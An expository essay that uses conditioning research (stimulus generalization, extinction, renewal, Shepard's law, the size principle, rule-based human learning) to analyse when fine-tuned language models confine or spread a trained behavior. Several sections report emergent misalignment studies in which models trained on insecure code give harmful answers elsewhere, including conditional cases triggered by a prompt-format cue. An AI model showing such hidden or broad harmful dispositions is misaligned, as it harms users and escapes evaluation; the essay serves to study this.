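# Stimulus generalization, discrimination learning and renewal as a guide to when trained networks confine or spread a behavior

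## Conditioning terms and the question about trained networks

Stimulus generalization is responding to a stimulus that never appeared in training because it resembles one that did. The practical question is where else a learner will show a behavior it picked up in one setting. A child bitten by a terrier may come to fear all dogs, only small dogs, or only the garden where it happened. Psychologists have studied this question for about a century, mostly with animals in small closed rooms. They have measured how far responses spread, what narrows them, and how a response that seemed gone can come back.

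The same question arises for language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants. Developers often train a finished model further on examples of a particular behavior. Sometimes the behavior stays with the task it came from, and sometimes it also appears in unrelated conversations, or only in prompts that resemble the training examples. Nobody can test every prompt, so a way to predict the outcome would be very useful. The animal and human findings might offer one, but conditioning research and machine learning use different terms, and some of the apparent matches between them are poor.

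### Two kinds of conditioning

In Pavlovian conditioning, a signal comes to produce a response because something important regularly follows it. Ivan Pavlov demonstrated this in *Conditioned Reflexes* (1927) with a dog that had often heard a metronome before feeding. Surgery had moved the opening of the dog's salivary duct to the outside of its cheek so that Pavlov could count drops of saliva. When the metronome sounded, saliva began to flow after 9 seconds, and eleven drops fell in 45 seconds. The dog also turned toward where food usually arrived and licked its lips. Food placed in the mouth brings saliva within a second or two without any learning, but the metronome does so only because of the dog's history. The response to the sight of food is also learned. Pavlov reported that puppies raised on milk alone by a Dr. Zitovich did not salivate at the sight of bread or meat at a few months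 old until they had eaten some on several occasions.

In operant conditioning, a behavior becomes more frequent because of what follows it. In the usual example, a rat in a box presses a lever more often because pressing it delivers a food pellet. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner (1937) distinguished the two kinds of conditioning by what the food depends on. The dog's food depends on a stimulus, the metronome, while the rat's depends on a response, the lever press. The experimenter therefore has to wait for the rat to press. Some rats hardly ever press unprompted, so Skinner first rewarded them for approaching the lever, then for lifting their noses toward it, and so on in small steps up to a full press.

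Both men used "reinforcement" to mean the arrival of the food, and the food itself is the reinforcer. Reinforcement can also depend on a signal. Suppose pressing the lever produces food only while a light is on. The light is then the S+, the stimulus in whose presence the response is reinforced, and the unlit box is the S−, in which it is not. Klein's *Stimulus Control Of Behavior* uses SD and SΔ for the same pair, as many textbooks do. Discrimination training presents both stimuli, and the rat learns to press in the light and not in the dark.

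At first, reinforcing presses in the light also strengthens pressing in the dark, and the experimenter has to leave those presses in the dark unreinforced until they drop away. Skinner thought the same was true of discrimination in general, that a reinforced behavior initially spreads and takes further training to confine. He wrote that the effect of an act of reinforcement is "necessarily more extensive than the actual contingency implies".

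### Extinction and context

Extinction is the decline of a learned response when reinforcement stops. In a later lecture of *Conditioned Reflexes*, Pavlov sounded the metronome for 30 seconds at two-minute intervals without feeding the same dog. On the last trial, the dog began salivating after 13 seconds and produced 3 drops. Pavlov continued the lecture, and when he sounded the metronome again 23 minutes later, the dog began salivating after 5 seconds and produced 6 drops.

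Pavlov concluded that extinction suppresses a response without destroying it. He also found that further trials without food deepened the extinction even after the response had reached zero, so the response took longer to return. Two dogs can therefore both produce no saliva and still differ in what they have learned. Psychologists call this the learning/performance distinction, and Bouton's *Glossary* explains it by noting that behavior may not always be an accurate indicator of knowledge. The distinction matters for networks because often the only evidence that a harmful behavior is gone is that its rate was zero on some test.

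Context is whatever is in the background while a learner learns or remembers. For an animal, this is mainly the chamber, with its smells, light and noise. Pavlov found that even an experimenter's blinking could spoil his measurements, so he moved the experimenter out of the room and eventually had a laboratory built with an isolating trench around it and soundproof compartments inside. Later researchers changed the background on purpose. Noba's teaching chapter *Conditioning and Learning* introduces renewal, in which an extinguished response can come back when the animal meets the old signal in a new room.

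### Fine-tuning and what it leaves behind

A language model computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible continuation is. The computation runs on a very large set of numbers, the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it works by changing those weights. In the most common form, supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the answer that the developer wants. The training program computes a loss,

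loss = −log p(answer | prompt),

which is large when the model gives the wanted answer a low probability. It then takes a small step that reduces the loss:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss.

Each training step adjusts the weights to lower the loss, using the gradient, which is how the loss would change with each weight. After many steps, the wanted answers become likely. The loss covers only the prompts in the training set, but the network uses the same weights for every other prompt. A step taken for one prompt can therefore shift the answers to others, and the formula doesn't determine how far.

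Supervised fine-tuning has no real counterpart to waiting for a rat to press a lever, because the developer supplies the answer. This is a little like a procedure Skinner discussed as "putting through", in which an experimenter lifts a dog's paw onto a lever and then feeds the dog. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning is closer to the rat experiment, because the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

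Fine-tuning leaves a network with a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A network can have a disposition that no current prompt brings out, just as glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf. The word refers to a pattern in the network's output probabilities and implies no wish or intention. Researchers estimate this pattern by drawing many answers and counting how often the behavior appears. For example, in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) drew 100 answers to each test question at temperature 1, which samples from the model's own probabilities without sharpening or flattening them.

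A disposition is context-gated when it shows only if particular features of the context are present. If B is the behavior and c the feature, then p(B | prompt with c) is well above p(B | the same prompt without c), which is near zero. For example, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mixture of ordinary chat and computer code with security flaws. The trained models gave almost no harmful answers to everyday questions, but they did give harmful answers when a system prompt (a standing instruction placed ahead of the user's message) told them to format their answers as a Python string. The definition covers only measurable behavior, so it does not settle whether the network has one tendency with a switch or two separate tendencies. Learning theorists have disputed the same question about extinction.

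Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior in a language model after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Dubiński and colleagues summarize the original case, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in contexts unrelated to code.

The result surprised people because they expected fine-tuning on a narrow task to change performance on that task and little else. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) opens with that expectation. Skinner started from the opposite expectation. A learning theorist of 1937 would have expected some spread from training that contained no S−, and would have asked how much and along which lines. That does not make emergent misalignment a case of stimulus generalization. The harm on unrelated questions is often worse than anything in the training data, whereas a rat that generalizes from one light to another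 still only presses the lever. The spread is also broad yet uneven across test questions, according to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*.

### Learning in the weights and learning in the prompt

Language models adapt in two ways. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the change persists in every later conversation. A model can also pick up a pattern from its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model shown five invented words with their translations may translate a sixth in the same style. The weights stay unchanged, and the effect ends once the examples leave the prompt. Rats have no such clean division, since everything a rat experiences may leave some trace in its nervous system.

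The findings on emergent misalignment concern the weights, but the prompt still matters because a cue in it can bring out a disposition that training put in the weights. This can look just like learning within the prompt. Researchers can distinguish the two by giving the same prompt to the model as it was before fine-tuning. If the harmful answers appear there too, they come from the prompt rather than the fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares base and fine-tuned models in this way, and adds control models given matched harmless training.

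Fixed weights also make networks easier to test than animals. To measure generalization, an experimenter usually presents many new stimuli without reinforcement, and the animal may learn during the test that responding to them brings no reward. The textbook chapter *Attention & Categorization* warns that this can happen even when each group of animals is tested with only one new stimulus. A network carries nothing over from one question to the next if each is asked in a fresh conversation, so a researcher can ask the same trained model thousands of questions without changing it.

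### How closely the terms match

The table lists four conditioning terms with their nearest counterparts in network training. Contrast examples are training examples from outside the target context that show the ordinary behavior, such as harmless chat mixed with insecure code.

| Conditioning | Network training | Match | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained stimulus | Training prompts | Close | Each is the input present while the response gains strength; the test uses other inputs |
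| S− | Contrast examples | Close | Each marks inputs where the behavior does not belong, though a contrast example also supplies a different answer |
| Extinction | Later corrective training | Loose | Extinction repeats the old signal and withholds the reinforcer; corrective training teaches new answers, often to other prompts |
| Chamber | Prompt format | Loose | The chamber surrounds the signal; format and question reach the network as one string of text |

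Even a close match between conditioning and fine-tuning has limits. Pavlov's dog heard the same metronome repeatedly, while a fine-tuning set may contain thousands of different prompts, and that variety could itself affect how far a behavior spreads. Distance is also harder to measure between prompts than between tones, because prompts have no built-in scale like frequency. Even frequency does not always match how similar tones sound. *Attention & Categorization* points out that people hear two notes an octave apart as more alike than notes closer in frequency.

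The mismatch over extinction is the most serious of the four. In extinction, the dog hears the metronome that used to signal food, but no food comes. Dubiński and colleagues tried to repair models trained on insecure code by fine-tuning them on helpful chat, which differed from the code in both format and subject. That resembles feeding the dog in the yard without ever sounding the metronome. If the old behavior later returns in a coding context, one possible reason is that the correction never reached that context, which would explain the return without any theory of extinction. When corrective training does reuse the old prompts, the closer animal procedure is counterconditioning, in which the old signal is paired with something of the opposite kind.

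What a successful correction shows is also not entirely clear. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective fine-tuning. Much of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for differences in response length. A drop in harmful answers may therefore partly reflect a surface feature of the corrective data, a concern that does not arise with a dog conditioned to a metronome.

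An experimenter can move a rat from one chamber to another and keep the tone the same. With a network, someone has to decide which part of the text is the signal and which is the background, and the network may divide it differently. Animals may also divide signal from background differently than the experimenter does. Pigeons have to learn what counts as the extinction context, according to *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* (2025). If so, the room the experimenter calls "context B" may not be the context the animal learns, and the analogy between chamber and prompt format is closer than it looks. The analogy remains loose until someone shows that animals and networks separate signal from background by similar means.

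### What an analogy permits

Bouton's glossary calls traits analogous when they have similar functions but differ in structure and evolutionary origin, and homologous when they share structure and origin. Bird and insect wings both produce flight, but knowing the bones of a bird's wing doesn't help us understand an insect's. Comparisons between animals and networks also need to be sorted, and they fall into three levels of strength.

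A similar result means that a rat and a model show the same pattern under roughly comparable conditions, such as a response that fades in one setting and returns in another. This justifies looking for the pattern in models and distrusting a clean test that covered only one setting. Numbers and remedies do not carry over from conditioning research to models. For example, Noba's chapter suggests that therapists hold exposure sessions in places where a patient is likely to relapse, such as the workplace. Corrective training across many prompt formats might likewise keep a response from returning in a model, but the rat results do not guarantee this, and only an experiment on models can settle it.

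The claim that two learners share a learning rule is much stronger. It means that the same equation describes how each learner changes after each experience. If so, whatever follows from the equation should hold for both, including odd effects that nobody has yet looked for in one of them. Because the claim supports so many inferences, it needs the most evidence. There is some reason to think it could be true, since changes are proportional to an error both in several theories of conditioning and in the standard methods of network training. But similar formulas are not enough, because the equation has to fit the behavior of the whole trained network, with its many layers and its earlier training.

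Two learners may also face the same problem even if they work differently inside. Training examples don't specify how broadly a learner should generalize from them. A set of insecure code fits both "write insecure code" and "harm the user" equally well, and any learner that sees only those examples, animal or machine, lacks the information to choose. We can still state firmly what a set of examples leaves open and which further example would settle it. For instance, a harmless answer to a medical question counts against the broader lesson. But we can't predict from this which lesson a given learner will draw, because that depends on the biases it already has. Rats that fall ill readily associate the illness with a flavor and are slow to associate it with a light or a tone, even when all of them came before the illness. Evolution gave rats that bias. A language model's biases come from the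 enormous body of text it was trained on before fine-tuning, and there is no reason to expect them to match a rat's.

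## How a response trained to one stimulus spreads to similar ones

When Pavlov trained a dog to salivate to a tone of 1,000 hertz, many untrained tones also produced saliva. The further a tone was from the trained one, the weaker the response. Touch gave the same result. In an experiment Pavlov describes, Dr. M. Petrova spaced five devices for touching the skin evenly along a dog's hind leg, from the paw to the pelvis, and trained the dog with the device on the paw. At first all five produced saliva.

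Pavlov thought this spread was useful to an animal. A predator's sound changes with its distance and the tension of its vocal cords, so prey that reacted only to the exact sound it had heard before would often react too late.

Pavlov also found that the timing of training could make a response spread much further. In his usual procedure, the signal was still on when the food arrived. Dr. Grossman instead touched a dog's skin, waited until a minute after the touch had ended, and then gave the dog acid, which produces saliva as food does. After this training, a cold stimulus and a musical tone produced saliva the first time Grossman tried them. The saliva came mostly after the new stimulus had ended, with about the same delay as after the trained touch. This was partly why Pavlov rejected the explanation that the new stimuli had only disturbed the dog and released a response it had once learned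 to the room. Unlike ordinary generalization, which was temporary and stayed within one sense, this kind lasted and crossed the senses. How far a response spreads therefore depends on the details of training as well as on resemblance.

### Pigeons and colored lights

Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish published some of the first generalization gradients, which are curves of response strength against distance from the trained stimulus, in 1956. They trained pigeons to peck a small disc, called a key, lit from behind by a single wavelength. Different groups learned with 530, 550, 580 or 600 nanometers, which people see as colors from green to orange.

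The pigeons worked on a variable-interval schedule, in which a peck brings food only after an unpredictable time has passed since the last food. *Stimulus control of lever-holding responses by rats along a light intensity dimension* (Crowley, 1977) explains that this suited the experiment because animals on such a schedule respond at a moderate, steady rate and keep responding for a long time after the food stops. Guttman and Kalish could therefore withhold food throughout the test and show each bird a range of colors repeatedly in random order. Each bird pecked enough to give its own full gradient. Pecking was fastest at the trained wavelength and fell off progressively on either side.

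Guttman and Kalish also tested whether the birds pecked at a new color because they mistook it for the training color. If so, the gradient should be narrow where pigeons easily tell neighboring colors apart and wide where they find it hard. But the gradients looked much alike around all the training wavelengths and did not match the measurements of pigeon color vision available at the time.

Later work has weakened that result. Honig and Urcuioli, in their review of the next 25 years of research, discuss the slope of the gradients in light of later reassessments of how well pigeons tell hues apart. Later experiments, which also adjusted the brightness of the lights to the pigeon's eye, found consistently steeper gradients in some parts of the spectrum than in others, so the ability to tell colors apart probably does affect the slope.

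A response can generalize from one stimulus to another even when the animal can tell them apart. Pavlov noted that even a slight change of pitch makes a dog turn its ears, so a dog can notice that a tone is new and still salivate to it. Likewise, a language model that gives harmful medical advice after training on insecure code may still distinguish medicine from code.

Some psychologists doubt that a gradient this orderly can arise without some experience of contrasting stimuli. The dispute goes back to Jenkins and Harrison's experiments with pigeons and tones.

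### What the test does to the gradient

Researchers report either an absolute gradient, which is the number of responses to each stimulus, or a relative gradient, which is each number divided by the animal's responses to the trained stimulus or by its total responses to all the stimuli. A bird that pecks 60 times at the trained color and 30 times at a neighboring color has the same relative gradient as one that pecks 20 times and 10 times, though its absolute gradient is three times as high. A behavior can therefore become stronger at every stimulus without its relative gradient becoming broader.

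Pavlov found that testing a tone without food could greatly change the response he was trying to measure. The first time he tried a tone close to the trained one, the response was often much weaker than normal. When he repeated the new tone without food, the response grew until it equaled the response to the trained tone, then shrank, and finally stayed at zero. He attributed the weak first response to the dog's attention to the novelty, which suppressed salivation until it wore off. Whatever the reason, the gradient measured in the same dog would differ depending on whether the experimenter stopped after one trial, several or many.

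Gradients also tend to get steeper as a test goes on, perhaps because the animal compares the test stimuli and learns to tell them apart. *Steepened generalization gradients after massed extinction to the CS* (1965) suggests that extinction itself could steepen the gradient, even if the animal saw only one stimulus. This can be tested by extinguishing responding to a single stimulus for a long period and then measuring the gradient. As the title indicates, gradients were steeper after this treatment, even though the animals could not compare stimuli during it. An experimenter might easily mistake a gradient steepened by extinction for a sign that the original training was precise.

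A smooth gradient can also come from a changing mix of distinct behaviors. Migler trained rats to press two keys in succession for a reward. When a clicker ran slowly, the rat had to wait six seconds between presses, and when it ran fast, the rat did not have to wait. At intermediate click rates the median waits were also intermediate, forming a typical gradient. As Crowley describes the results, however, individual waits were either short or close to six seconds, and only the proportions changed. Similarly, pigeons shown unfamiliar colors in an experiment by Blough pecked with much the same rhythm as before but took more long breaks.

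The same problem arises with any average score for a language model. A middling score for harmfulness could come from many mildly bad answers, or from a few terrible ones among many fine ones. The two cases would need different remedies, and a developer can tell them apart only by reading the individual answers.

### Shepard's law

Gradients from different experiments are hard to compare because physical units such as nanometers may not match how different two stimuli seem to an animal. The psychologist Roger Shepard approached the problem from the other end. He took the responses to every pair of stimuli in a set and looked for an arrangement of points in which response strength depended only on the distance between them. He called the result a psychological space. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987), Shepard reported that, to a good approximation,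 generalization in such a space decays exponentially:

g(d) = exp(−kd)

Here g is the probability that the response carries over to a new stimulus, d is its distance from the trained one, and k sets how quickly the curve falls. Each equal step away from the trained stimulus cuts the probability by the same proportion.

The curve could have come out straight or bell-shaped, even though the distances come from the same responses they are supposed to explain. The method uses only the rank order of those responses, and it has to find one position for each stimulus that works for all the pairs at once. According to *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, the data that fit the law include people's confusions between speech sounds and between circles of different sizes, and responses to colors by people and pigeons.

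Shepard also gave a reason for the exponential shape. Suppose a bird eats a berry and falls ill. Other berries of the same kind will also be poisonous, but the bird doesn't know how much berries of that kind vary in color. In Shepard's terms, the poisonous berries occupy a "consequential region" of the space, and the bird has met one point in it. The bird has to judge how likely it is that a second berry, a distance d from the first, falls in the same region.

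Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, outline the reasoning, and for stimuli along a single line the calculation is short:

1. Before eating anything, the learner expects regions of length s with probability density k exp(−ks). The average length is then 1/k. This choice assumes as little as possible beyond the average.
2. A long region is more likely than a short one to include the first berry, in proportion to its length. Once the berry has turned out to be poisonous, the density becomes k²s exp(−ks).
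3. A region of length s that includes the first berry also includes the second with probability 1 − d/s, provided s is greater than d. Otherwise it can't include both.
4. Averaging over all the possible lengths gives g(d) = ∫ k²s exp(−ks)(1 − d/s) ds, taken from s = d to infinity, and this works out to exactly exp(−kd).

The constant k is the inverse of the region length the learner expects. If the learner expects regions about 20 units long, k is 1/20, and the response carries over with probability 0.61 at 10 units from the trained stimulus, 0.37 at 20 and 0.14 at 40. A learner that expects larger regions generalizes more widely from the same single example. Shepard found that other reasonable expectations about length change the shape of the curve very little, although it is then only roughly exponential.

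The law has held fairly well beyond the simple stimuli of the early experiments. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) reports support for it with natural images, including pictures of animals, fruits and vegetables, although similarity and generalization were much more strongly linked in some domains than in others.

*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed evidence from insects to humans and found that a Gaussian, or bell curve, usually describes generalization gradients better than an exponential, which comes to a sharp point at the trained stimulus. The two findings may conflict less than they appear to, because uncertainty about exactly where a stimulus lies would round off that point.

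A bigger problem for any law based on distance alone is that the direction of the difference between stimuli sometimes matters. Ghirlanda and Enquist found that when a stimulus varies in intensity, such as loudness or brightness, responding often keeps rising beyond the trained value. The same can happen with size. In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats that had learned to approach a panel of a certain length approached one twice as long even more strongly. An untrained stimulus can therefore produce more of a behavior than the trained one, even when training included no contrasting stimulus.

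An exponential curve does not prove that the learner reasons about regions. Frank (2018), in *The Price equation program*, argues that the shape follows simply from the lack of a natural zero on any reasonable perceptual scale. Adding a constant a to every distance should then leave the pattern unchanged, and an exponential has this property because exp(−k(d + a)) is exp(−kd) multiplied by a constant. If Frank is right, very different learners could produce the same curve, so finding it in a language model would be only weak evidence of a shared learning rule.

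Shepard and Kannappan did build a small network that reproduces the law. It had 20 input units, one for each stimulus along a line, and above them layers of units that responded to wider and wider ranges of stimuli. Each of these units stood for a possible region. After a reinforced response, the connection from unit j to the response changed by

Δw = λ × aⱼ × (1 − r),

where λ is the learning rate, aⱼ is the unit's activity and r is the current strength of the response. The change shrinks as the response approaches 1. Training on one stimulus produced an exponential gradient, but the designers had built the layers and made the connections to the wider units weaker, so the network started with the right expectations about size. Nobody sets such expectations by hand in a language model.

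More training on the same stimulus raised the whole generalization curve in this network without changing its relative shape. A learner that reasons about where its examples come from can behave quite differently.

### Why several examples can narrow a response

Shepard's original law concerns a single example. In 2001, Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended his account to several by adding an assumption about how a learner comes to see them. Suppose that someone picks examples at random from the true region. Any particular example then has probability 1/size if it lies in the region, and n independent examples have probability

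p(examples | region) = 1/sizeⁿ,

or zero if any of them lies outside. Smaller regions that still contain all the examples therefore receive more support. This is the size principle.

Suppose a narrow region of 10 possible stimuli lies inside a wide region of 100, and three examples drawn at random from the true region all fall in the narrow one. The probability of drawing those three is 1/10³, or one in a thousand, if the narrow region is the true one, and 1/100³, or one in a million, if the wide one is. The evidence favors the narrow region by 1,000 to 1, because three random examples from the wide region would all land in the narrow one only one time in a thousand.

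The learner combines this ratio with its prior, which is how plausible it found each region beforehand. With equal priors, the chance that the consequence extends to the rest of the wide region is about 9 percent after one example, 1 percent after two and 0.1 percent after three. A learner that initially favored the wide region by 50 to 1 would favor the narrow one by 20 to 1 after three examples.

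The learner in this calculation gets evidence that the region is narrow without ever seeing a stimulus outside it go unrewarded. It assumes that if the region were wider, some examples would have come from the other nine-tenths.

Variety among the examples has the opposite effect. Tenenbaum and Griffiths imagine a doctor who wants to know which levels of a hormone are healthy. If three healthy patients have levels of 55, 57 and 60, the smallest range that covers them is 5 units long, and a range 10 units longer gets (5/15)³, or about 4 percent, as much support. If the patients have levels of 30, 50 and 60 instead, the smallest range is 30 units long, and a range 10 units longer gets (30/40)³, or about 42 percent, as much support. It is therefore much more plausible that the healthy range extends beyond the examples when they are widely spread.

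A region can also be a set of separate points on a scale. Someone who has to guess a mathematical rule from the numbers 60, 30 and 50 will think 80 is more likely to fit than 47, because 80 is also a multiple of ten. The doctor, given the same numbers, would choose 47 because the doctor is considering a different set of possible regions. Allowing regions of this kind helps the account handle stimuli that have no obvious scale, such as sentences, and covers much of how people generalize by meaning.

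Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, developed a more direct test of the size principle and found broad support for it across a varied collection of datasets. They still called the case for treating the principle as a law far from conclusive.

The size principle also depends entirely on the assumption about how examples are sampled. Suppose a forager tries mushrooms as she comes across them, and three turn out to be edible. She would have found the same three whether the edible kinds were few or many, so every region that includes all three fits the results equally well, whatever its size. Tenenbaum and Griffiths call this weak sampling, and Shepard assumed it. The size principle assumes strong sampling, which is much closer to what happens when a guide deliberately picks out edible mushrooms to show her. Even then, the principle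 can mislead her if the guide shows only the kinds that grow near the path.

Conditioning experiments usually violate strong sampling as well, because the experimenter repeats one stimulus instead of drawing independent examples from a region of stimuli. If a dog treated a thousand repetitions of a tone as independent draws, it should respond almost only to that tone. Pavlov reported that more than a thousand reinforced repetitions never produced an absolute distinction from neighboring tones. In a later comparison of short and long training on a variable-interval schedule, long training raised the absolute gradient but left the relative one slightly flatter, so the stronger response was no more confined to the trained stimulus.

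Ordinary supervised fine-tuning resembles weak sampling in that its loss depends on how probable the answer is given the prompt, not on how the developer chose the prompt. A model that writes insecure code only when users ask for code can therefore have the same loss as one that harms users whatever they ask, however many examples the training set holds. Training may still tend toward the narrow behavior for other reasons, such as the network's earlier training or the ease of reaching that behavior through small changes in the weights, but a developer can't count on the number of examples alone to keep the behavior confined.

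## How people generalize by meaning, rule and instruction

Pavlov's tones resembled one another physically, as did Guttman and Kalish's colored lights. Words can resemble each other in sound or in meaning, and often do so in only one of these ways. "Surf" sounds like "serf" but means much the same as "wave". An experimenter can therefore train a response to "surf" and test whether "serf" or "wave" also produces it.

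### Words that share a meaning

G. H. S. Razran conditioned people to salivate to four words and reported in 1939 that they also salivated to a synonym and a homophone of each, and more to the synonym. Riess (1940), in *Semantic Conditioning Involving the Galvanic Skin Reflex*, repeated the experiment with Razran's words but measured changes in the skin's electrical resistance instead of saliva. He first recorded his students' reactions to 50 words typed on cards. He then paired four of the words with a loud buzzer until each word alone produced at least three times its original reaction on three out of four successive trials. Finally, he showed the students the synonyms and homophones. The table gives the percentage by which each reaction had risen.

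| Trained word | Homophone | Synonym |
|---|---|---|
| style: 633 | stile: 33 | fashion: 33 |
| freeze: 220 | frieze: 140 | chill: 190 |
| surf: 255 | serf: 76 | wave: 147 |
| urn: 276 | earn: 129 | vase: 194 |
| Mean: 346 | Mean: 94.5 | Mean: 141 |

On average, reactions rose by a higher percentage for the synonyms, but the evidence is weak. Each row is based on only four to nine students, and the first row shows no difference. In the last row, the reactions to "earn" and "vase" both rose by 175 microamperes, and "vase" has the higher percentage only because it started lower. Riess also gives no later readings for unrelated words, so some of the rise in both columns may just be because the students had become jumpy after hearing many buzzers.

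Other laboratories found similar effects with different bodily responses. *An objective investigation of the dynamics of semantic systems* draws on several of these studies and concludes that normal adults link words most strongly by meaning.

"Meaning" covers several relations between words, however, and each leads to different predictions. In a thesis on verbal conditioning, Smith found that the spread of a response from one word to another was unrelated to how differently people rated the words' connotations. Smith concluded that the spread may instead depend on how often one word brings the other to mind.

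More recent experiments have used fear of a mild electric shock. Lee, Hayes and Lovibond (2018), in *Peak Shift and Rules in Human Generalization*, describe one by Dunsmoor and Murphy, who found that people generalized more readily from typical members of a category to atypical ones than the reverse. Physical similarity was identical in both cases, and distance is the same in both directions, so no law based on distance alone can produce this result. An account based on regions can, if people infer a larger region from a typical example. Someone who gets a shock after seeing a sparrow might conclude that birds are dangerous, but after seeing a penguin they might conclude only that penguins are.

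### A rule that reverses the response

In all these cases, the new stimulus gets a weaker version of the trained response, but a rule can make people give the opposite response. Shanks and Darby (1998), in *Feature-Based and Rule-Based Generalization in Human Associative Learning*, asked people to predict allergic reactions to foods. Foods A and B each caused an allergy when eaten alone, but not when eaten together. Foods C and D were harmless alone but caused an allergy together. Both patterns follow the rule that a pair has the opposite effect to its parts.

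*Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans* (Maes, De Filippo and colleagues, 2015) describes the test that followed. Participants had also learned that foods I and J each caused an allergy, but they had never seen the two together. People who generalize by shared features should expect the pair to cause an allergy, because each food does, while people who apply the rule should expect no allergy. Participants gave both answers, and those who had mastered the training were much more likely to use the rule.

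Most theories of association can explain how people learn the training patterns. They treat a pair as having a feature of its own, in addition to the features of its parts, and the learner adds up the strengths of everything present. If A and B each have a strength of 1 and the pair feature has a strength of −2, the prediction for A and B together is

1 + 1 − 2 = 0,

which is correct. But the pair feature of I and J is new and has no strength yet, so the prediction for that pair is

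1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

The learner should then expect an allergy even more strongly than for either food alone. A defender of these theories could reply that some of the −2 might carry over to the new pair because pairs resemble each other. Maes and colleagues accept this explanation for experiments that train only the first pattern. But Shanks and Darby also trained a pair that did cause an allergy, which should offset any general tendency to treat pairs as safe.

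Maes and colleagues gave the same kind of problem to animals. They trained 24 rats for 27 days to press a lever for water, with buzzers, tones, clicks and lights in place of foods. They then introduced two new signals, rewarding both for half of the rats and neither for the other half. When the two signals first came on together, no rat followed the rule. Rats that had earned water with each signal pressed a lot, and the others hardly pressed. In a corresponding task, 48 people pressed a space bar for points, and 26 of them followed the rule. In a second experiment, with Chinese characters as stimuli, 16 of 25 people followed the rule, but none of six pigeons did.

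Despite these results, rats and pigeons may be able to learn some rules. Rats have generalized simpler rules about the order of events, according to Maes and colleagues, and the animals in these experiments had seen only one or two complete examples of the opposites rule. People also find this rule hard. Even those who have mastered the training fall back on shared features when they have to do another task at the same time.

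### When people can name the difference

Rules also affect how people respond to simple colors. In *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*, Livesey and McLaren (2009) taught students to press one key for a certain green and another for a very slightly bluer green. Trials with abstract patterns separated the color trials, making it difficult to compare the colors directly. Of 102 students in the second experiment, 74 learned well enough to be included. They then sorted eight colors ranging from green to greenish blue, without feedback. At the end, Livesey and McLaren asked them how the two training colors had differed.

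Throughout the test, the 42 students who could describe the difference were more accurate the further a color was from the training colors, a pattern called a monotonic gradient. This makes sense if they were using a rule such as "left for bluer", which is easiest to apply to the bluest squares.

The other 32 students described the difference wrongly or had not noticed one. In the first third of the test, their accuracy was highest for colors a little beyond the training colors and lower at the extremes. This pattern, called peak shift, is common in animals after discrimination training. By the end of the test, accuracy no longer dropped at the extremes. Nobody had told these students anything new, but the wider range of colors made it obvious that the squares differed in blueness. Livesey and McLaren conclude that the students began by responding to physical similarity and switched to a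 rule once they could put it into words.

The students who could describe the difference had also been more accurate during training, so the two groups differed in how much they had learned. That could instead explain why the groups started the test differently, but it less easily explains why the second group changed during a test that gave no feedback.

### Rules and the shape of a fear gradient

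Lee, Hayes and Lovibond tested whether the rule a person reports predicts that person's gradient. In their second experiment, a blue-green circle came with a shock 75 percent of the time. One group also saw a slightly greener or bluer circle that never came with a shock. Participants then turned a dial to show how strongly they expected a shock for each of 11 colors between green and blue, and then described the rule they thought applied.

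In the group that had seen both circles, 14 of the 33 people reported a directional rule, such as "the greener the circle, the more likely the shock". Their expectation of shock climbed steeply between the two training colors and stayed high to the end of the range. Another 18 reported that shock depended on similarity to the shocked circle. Their expectation peaked around that circle and fell off on both sides. The same training therefore produced gradients of two shapes, and the rule a person reported indicated which shape they showed.

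Averaging the two kinds of gradient hid this. The group seemed to expect a shock most at a color just beyond the shocked one, but only one of the 18 people in the similarity group clearly showed that pattern individually. As an invented example, suppose people with a similarity rule give ratings of 80 at the shocked color, 78 one step beyond it and 30 at the end of the range, while people with a direction rule give 70, 80 and 90. The averages are 75, 79 and 60, so the highest average is one step beyond the shocked color, even though neither kind of person gives their highest rating there.

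The results show what people expected, which may differ from what they feared. Lee, Hayes and Lovibond also measured skin responses, but these varied so much that they showed no significant effects. Because participants described their rules after the test, some may have worked out a rule while answering, or inferred one from their own answers.

The procedure also shows how much people can learn from instructions. For the first two thirds of the training, the shock electrodes were off and a picture replaced the shock. The electrodes were off again during the color test, and the experimenter asked participants to answer as if the electrodes were still connected. Participants still learned the task and produced orderly gradients. Lee, Hayes and Lovibond cite several other experiments in which instructions changed the rules people formed, and therefore how they generalized.

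### One learning process or two

Psychologists disagree about whether explaining these results requires more than one kind of learning. On the simplest view, people and animals learn associations between a stimulus's features and an outcome, and a response spreads to whatever shares those features. Models of this kind fit animal gradients closely. People can also generalize much like pigeons when the stimuli are hard to describe. Livesey and McLaren cite an experiment by Wills and Mackintosh in which people and pigeons learned to sort arrangements of abstract shapes and produced very similar peak-shifted gradients.

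On the two-process view, people also learn such associations, but they can override them with a rule they have put into words. Livesey and McLaren argue that associations alone cannot easily explain why their students' responses changed during the test. An associative model can produce a monotonic gradient only if each color activates a wide range of features. To account for the change, that range would have to be narrow at the start of the test and wide at the end for the same student. Unrewarded trials should also weaken associations, yet accuracy at the extremes went up.

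Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, found that participants went back to responding by similarity, and showed a peak shift, when the rule applied less well during the test. The same group produced both the rule-based gradient and the peak-shifted one, depending on whether the rule had applied on the previous trial. That comparison was post hoc, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but we would expect this result if people had learned the colors themselves alongside the rule.

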